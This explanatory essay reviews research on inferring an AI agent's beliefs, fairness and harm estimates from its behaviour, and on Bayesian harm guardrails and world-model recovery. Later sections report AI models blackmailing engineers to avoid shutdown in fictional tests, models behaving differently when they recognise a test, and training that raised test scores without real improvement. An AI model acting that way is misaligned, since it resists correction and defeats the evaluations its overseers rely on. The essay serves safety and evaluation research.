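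$$\Upsilon(d,c)=\mathbb{E}_{\widehat{P}}[\,Y_{d,z_1}\mid z_0,c\,]-\mathbb{E}_{\widehat{P}}[\,Y_d\mid z_0,c\,]$$

By this definition, an agent "intends" to be fair if the gap is zero for every decision in every context. If u is the average utility that the observer has recorded for these people, Theorem 5 states that

$$-u\;\le\;\Upsilon(d,c)\;\le\;1-u,$$

and that the bound is tight. A grounded agent agrees with the observer about u. But nobody has ever observed a member of z₀ as a member of z₁, so the agent may believe that their average utility would then have been anything from 0 to 1. When someone forces a variable to a value, as in Theorem 1, the people who already had that value help the observer. The fairness gap concerns only people who didn't have it, so more data can't narrow the interval.

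The interval of possible gaps always has width 1 and contains zero, so behaviour can never show that an agent intends to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair. For example, if a treatment works for 70% of z₀, the gap can be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3.

The bounds do exclude some beliefs. If a treatment works for 95% of people in group z₀, the agent can't believe that belonging to z₀ reduces their chances by more than 5 percentage points. It may still believe that belonging to z₀ greatly improves their chances.

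Calling the gap an intention is also a stretch, and Bellot and colleagues put the word in quotation marks. The gap measures a belief about how group membership affects outcomes. An AI that correctly believed a drug works less well for women would have a large gap without any wish to treat women worse.

In an appendix, Bellot and colleagues consider direct discrimination, which compares forcing everyone into context c and group z₁ with forcing them into c and group z₀. They state that behaviour can bound this gap, unlike the counterfactual one, and prove the bounds in Theorem 9. But the contrast is weaker than they suggest, because the interval their formulas give always contains zero and is never narrower than 1. Its width is 2 − P(c), where P(c) is the proportion of people in the context.

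Suppose everyone is in the same context, the two groups are equally large, and a treatment works for 90% of group z₁ and 40% of group z₀. The direct gap then lies between −0.25 and 0.75. If only one person in ten is in the context, with the same group sizes and success rates, the gap lies between −0.925 and 0.975. An observer who knew that group and outcome had no hidden common cause, and that the agent believed this too, could subtract one success rate from the other and get a direct gap of 0.5.

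### What the agent believes about harm

A decision harms someone, on the definition that Bellot and colleagues use, if that person would have been better off under a baseline decision. When the utility is either success or failure, the expected harm of decision d compared with baseline d₀ is

$$\Omega(d,d_0,c)=\mathbb{E}_{\widehat{P}}[\max\{0,\,Y_{d_0}-Y_d\}\mid c\,].$$

The harm an agent expects from a decision is the proportion of people for whom it thinks the baseline decision would succeed and the chosen one would fail. The observer knows how often each decision succeeds, but not how often both would succeed for the same person, because nobody receives both.

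Let a be the success rate of the baseline and b that of the chosen decision. Theorem 6 in the preprint puts the harm between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b), which is wrong. If both decisions always succeed, nobody is harmed, but the printed lower bound is 1. The proof correctly identifies harm as the case in which the baseline succeeds and the chosen decision fails, but then applies the bounds for the case in which both succeed. The correct bounds are

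$$\max(0,\,a-b)\;\le\;\Omega\;\le\;\min(a,\,1-b).$$

The error remains in the published ICML paper, which has the same upper bound, min(a, b). If the baseline always succeeds and the chosen decision always fails, this bound is 0 even though the decision harms everyone.

The correction changes the result for the medical AI. For treatment 0, with treatment 1 as the baseline, a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. The printed formula puts the expected harm between 0 and 0.4, but the correct range is 0.2 to 0.6. So a grounded AI must believe that treatment 0 harms at least one patient in five. Whenever the baseline succeeds more often than the chosen decision, an observer can use the corrected bounds to show that the agent expects to cause harm. The claim in the paper's introduction that behaviour can't reveal an AI's perception of harm therefore holds only for the exact amount.

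A treatment with better average results can still harm some patients. The possible harm from treatment 1 compared with treatment 0 ranges from 0 to 0.4. An AI that prescribes the more successful treatment might therefore believe that it harms nobody, or that it harms two in five patients, who would have recovered on the other treatment.

These ranges apply to the original environment, where the observer knows both success rates. With the second drug, if treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the expected harm of treatment 0 could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. An AI acting on Model A would expect treatment 0 to harm 60% of patients, while one acting on Model B would expect 20%.

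## What do the limits mean for testing real AI systems?

The main theorems apply to an agent whose beliefs about the observed environment are exactly right and who always chooses what it believes to be best. Real AI systems are unlikely to meet either condition perfectly. Bellot and colleagues show how to relax both conditions, which widens the bounds. They also show how some knowledge of causes can narrow the bounds again.

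### Rough beliefs and rough choices

An agent is approximately grounded when its probabilities are close to the real ones. In the medical example, Bellot and colleagues measure closeness by total variation distance. A distance of 0.1 means the agent's probability for any event is off by at most 10 percentage points. The observer calculates the bound for every set of beliefs within that distance and keeps the lowest result.

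Bellot and colleagues estimated this minimum by drawing beliefs at random near the recorded frequencies and discarding those that were too far away. The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 fell from −0.4 to −0.55, and the lowest in favour of treatment 0 fell from −0.8 to −0.88. But random draws tend to miss the worst case, which we can find exactly from the formula for the bound:

$$\Delta_{1>0}\;\ge\;\widehat{P}_1(Z=1,Y=1)+\widehat{P}_0(Z=1,Y=0)-1$$

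The two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2 in the record, but the AI might believe that they are 0.3 and 0.1, so the true minimum is −0.6. With the treatments swapped, the probabilities are 0 and 0.2. Only the second can fall, so the minimum is −0.9. The difference is small here, but sampling always errs in the dangerous direction, because it may lead the observer to exclude an action that some admissible set of beliefs would favour.

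A tolerance of 0.1 also permits serious mistakes about rare cases. If one patient in ten has some feature, an AI could be wrong about the outcome for all of them and still count as approximately grounded.

Bellot and colleagues allow for imperfect choices by supposing that the agent may overlook small differences in expected utility. It reliably avoids a decision only if another is better by more than a margin λ, so we can rule out a decision only if the lowest possible gap exceeds λ instead of zero. This assumption covers an agent that is careless when little is at stake, but not one that occasionally blunders regardless of the stakes.

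Both relaxations raise the proportion of the record that must have had Z=1 before the observer can exclude treatment 0. With success rates of 1 and 0.5 and no context, the requirements are these:

| Largest error in beliefs | Margin λ | Z=1 needed in more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% of cases |
| 0 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 87% |

Knowledge of causes can greatly lower the requirement. In one of the paper's examples, the observer and the AI both know that a recorded variable W accounts for any hidden common cause of Z and Y. Among patients with the same W, forcing Z to be 1 then has the same results as observing that it is 1.

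Suppose that W is whether the patient exercises, that 40% of patients have Z=1, and that half of those exercise. Treatment 1 works for everyone with Z=1, while treatment 0 works for 80% of those who exercise and 20% of those who don't. The second drug might change how many people exercise, so the proportion who exercise could be anywhere from 20% to 80% once everyone takes it. Treatment 0 would then succeed in at most 68% of patients and treatment 1 in all of them. The gap is at least 0.32, so the observer can exclude treatment 0. Without W, the observer could never have excluded a treatment using a value of Z that occurred in only 40% of cases.

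But the assumption has to be true, and it is false in the paper's medical example. Treatment 1 worked for every patient whose Z was naturally 1. If such a W existed, the treatment would also work for every patient whose Z was forced to 1, but under Model A, the correct model, it works for only 80% of them.

### What the theory leaves out

The guarantees assume unlimited data, so Bellot and colleagues advise caution with small samples. For example, when 80% of patients have Z=1, the lower bound in favour of treatment 1 is 0.2. With only 20 patients on each treatment, the standard error of that bound would be about 0.14, so the observer couldn't confidently exclude treatment 0. With 200 on each, the standard error would be about 0.04.

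The paper's models also leave out feedback and don't naturally describe systems that change continuously. The bounds may therefore be unreliable for systems such as an AI that adjusts a drug's dose as the patient's blood pressure responds.

Some agents follow rules that override expected utility. For example, a developer might train the medical AI never to give treatment 1 to pregnant patients, whatever the expected benefit. The observer might correctly calculate that treatment 0 has lower expected utility for these patients and predict that the AI won't prescribe it, but the AI would.

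The bounds don't use what an AI system says. Bellot and colleagues doubt that a language model's answer about what it would do in a new environment would necessarily match its actions. For example, a model might call an attack harmful when asked about it, but later carry it out. Its answer could still have been sincere, because a model can believe that an action is harmful and take it anyway if it isn't trying to avoid harm. Even an honest answer about harm may therefore be a poor guide to what the model will do.

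### Possible is not the same as likely

An action that the observer can't exclude may still be very unlikely, because the world models that would lead to it may be implausible. In the medical example, the record leaves six outcomes open when Z is forced to 1, one for each of three patient types under each treatment. If we decide each outcome by tossing a coin, we get 64 equally likely models. The AI prefers treatment 1 in 42 of them, is indifferent in 15, and prefers treatment 0 in only 7, including Model B.

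An observer who accepted these odds would expect treatment 1, although the theorems exclude neither treatment. The odds come entirely from the coin, because all 64 models predict the same record. If the odds were wrong, no amount of data from the original environment would correct them.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, do use probabilities to decide when an agent's action is too likely to cause harm and should be blocked. They compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the evidence, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. Following the majority is risky because the member who is right may be in the minority. A safer rule is to use the highest probability of harm given by any member whose theory is still plausible enough.

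The method starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory stays in this set at all times with a probability of at least 95% if α is less than 0.05 times the true theory's prior probability. (Other confidence levels work the same way.) The highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set is then a safe upper limit on the true probability. If the true theory started at 1%, α would have to be below 0.0005, so the method would have to keep some very unlikely theories.

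Bengio and colleagues tested this cautious method on a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten options, where a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion and ended the run. Over 10,000 runs with a very small α, the method prevented most explosions by forbidding almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. With α near 1, the method rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories.

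Suppose Models A and B are the only two theories, equally likely at the start, and a failed treatment counts as harm. Since both models predict the same record, both stay in the set no matter how many ordinary patients the observer adds to the record. For patients on the second drug, the limit on harm is 80% for treatment 0 (from Model A) and 60% for treatment 1 (from Model B). These are also the worst failure rates Theorem 1 allows, so in this example, where the data can't distinguish the theories, the probabilistic method is no more informative than the worst case.

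Bellot and colleagues try to predict which action an agent will choose, while Bengio and colleagues check an action the agent has already proposed. A hospital could use such a check without knowing which world model its AI holds. The check would need a prior that includes the true theory, and a way of estimating harm that the AI couldn't exploit.

### Giving the agent new goals

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens and colleagues, reconstructs how an environment works from an agent's policy alone. This doesn't contradict the bounds, because the observer in that paper can set the agent's goals, whereas the bounds apply to an observer who can't.

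Suppose an agent can press a button that opens a door with probability p. The observer lets it choose between two goals, opening the door exactly six times in nine presses or exactly seven times, and the agent's first action shows which it has chosen. If p is 0.73, a competent agent will prefer seven to six. It will also prefer seven to eight if offered that choice. From these two choices the observer can infer that p lies between 0.7 and 0.8, and longer series of presses give a more precise estimate. This version of the method comes from *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the either-or goals of Richens and colleagues.

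Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more reliable or masters longer sequences of goals. They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimate's average error still fell as the agents mastered longer sequences. The method can also recover an agent's own beliefs, true or false, if we assume the agent pursues its goals competently according to those beliefs.

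This method wouldn't distinguish Model A from Model B. The two models agree about ordinary patients, so they would recommend the same choices whatever goal the observer set for treating them. The method could help if the AI were able to give the second drug itself, because forcing Z would then be one of its actions and the observer could set goals that depended on the result.

Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment, whereas the medical example depends on a hidden patient type. They point out that adapting to a new environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Their observer can therefore learn enough to predict what the agent will do under new goals, but not what it will do after someone changes how a variable works.

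Requiring competence at every goal is unrealistic in large environments. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent is less than optimal and always responds the same way to a given state and goal, it will do arbitrarily badly at some sufficiently long goal. They therefore examine one transition at a time, meaning the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. If the agent does well at goals that depend only on that transition, its implied estimate of the probability must be nearly right. In one comparison, for sequences of 100 steps, their guarantee limits the error to 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier theorem.

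In a maze with 625 positions, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed this check, and the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. However, the check can only show whether the agent knows something the auditor already knows, because the auditor needs the true probability or a good estimate of it from a simulator or recorded data.

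Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent falls short on a set of goals, there is always a false world model under which the same policy would look competent. An observer who sees only the policy therefore can't tell whether the agent is a poor planner with true beliefs or a good planner with false ones. Grounding removes this ambiguity, but only for the observed environment.

### Which tests are worth running?

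Since more tests on ordinary patients can't narrow the bounds, the developer needs tests that resemble deployment. If the medical AI also learned from a trial in which everyone took the second drug, the observer would know the gap exactly.

Testing only patients whose Z is already 1 would raise the proportion with Z=1 to 100%, but the guarantee would cover only such patients. The test would leave out the people whose blood pressure the drug changes.

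When many variables will change at once in deployment, it helps to force even some of them to their deployment values during testing. Suppose ten variables each have their deployment value in 90% of test cases, independently of one another. All ten have the right value in only 35% of cases, which is too few to exclude any action. If the developer forces five of them, all ten have the right value in 59% of cases. Assuming that the AI sees no context and its decision doesn't affect these variables, the observer can then exclude an action whose success rate is at least 70 percentage points below another's.

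The same reasoning shows why it matters whether an AI can recognise a test. Let Z indicate whether the situation is a test or real use. The observer has only seen cases where Z is "test", so deployment sets Z to a value the observer has never seen. Without further assumptions, the observer can't rule out any behaviour, because the AI may believe that the same action has quite different consequences in real use.

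Because of Theorem 3, developers need to know how real users will differ from test users, not just that they will. They have to specify which changes a guarantee based on behaviour covers, and it no longer holds if other changes occur in deployment. Bengio and colleagues make the related point that finding no bad behaviour in an evaluation doesn't guarantee safety.

### Evidence from internals and training

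Evidence from inside a system could rule out world models that are consistent with its behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that probes may reveal knowledge an agent fails to use because it plans badly, which a method based on its policy could miss. But a probe that reads the AI's estimate of a patient's blood pressure wouldn't distinguish Model A from Model B, since both contain that variable.

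Researchers could also edit the AI's internal representation so that it registers Z=1. If the AI took this for an ordinary reading, it would prescribe treatment 1 under either model, because that treatment did better among patients whose Z was naturally 1. The two models would lead to different prescriptions only if the edit made the AI represent that a drug had fixed the patient's blood pressure.

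Developers' knowledge of how they trained a system can also help them interpret its test results. Anthropic had found that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to train this behaviour away. Training a model directly on cases like the test improved its score on the test but not its results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas, which is quite a different task, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

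The experiments illustrate the problem but don't test the theorems, because they didn't establish the models' utilities or check that their beliefs were grounded. A model could score well on the test without behaving better elsewhere, and a developer who knew that the training cases resembled the test would have had reason to trust the score less.

Knowing the final stage of a model's training may not be enough to predict its behaviour either. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning them on examples of it. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents they had seen first.
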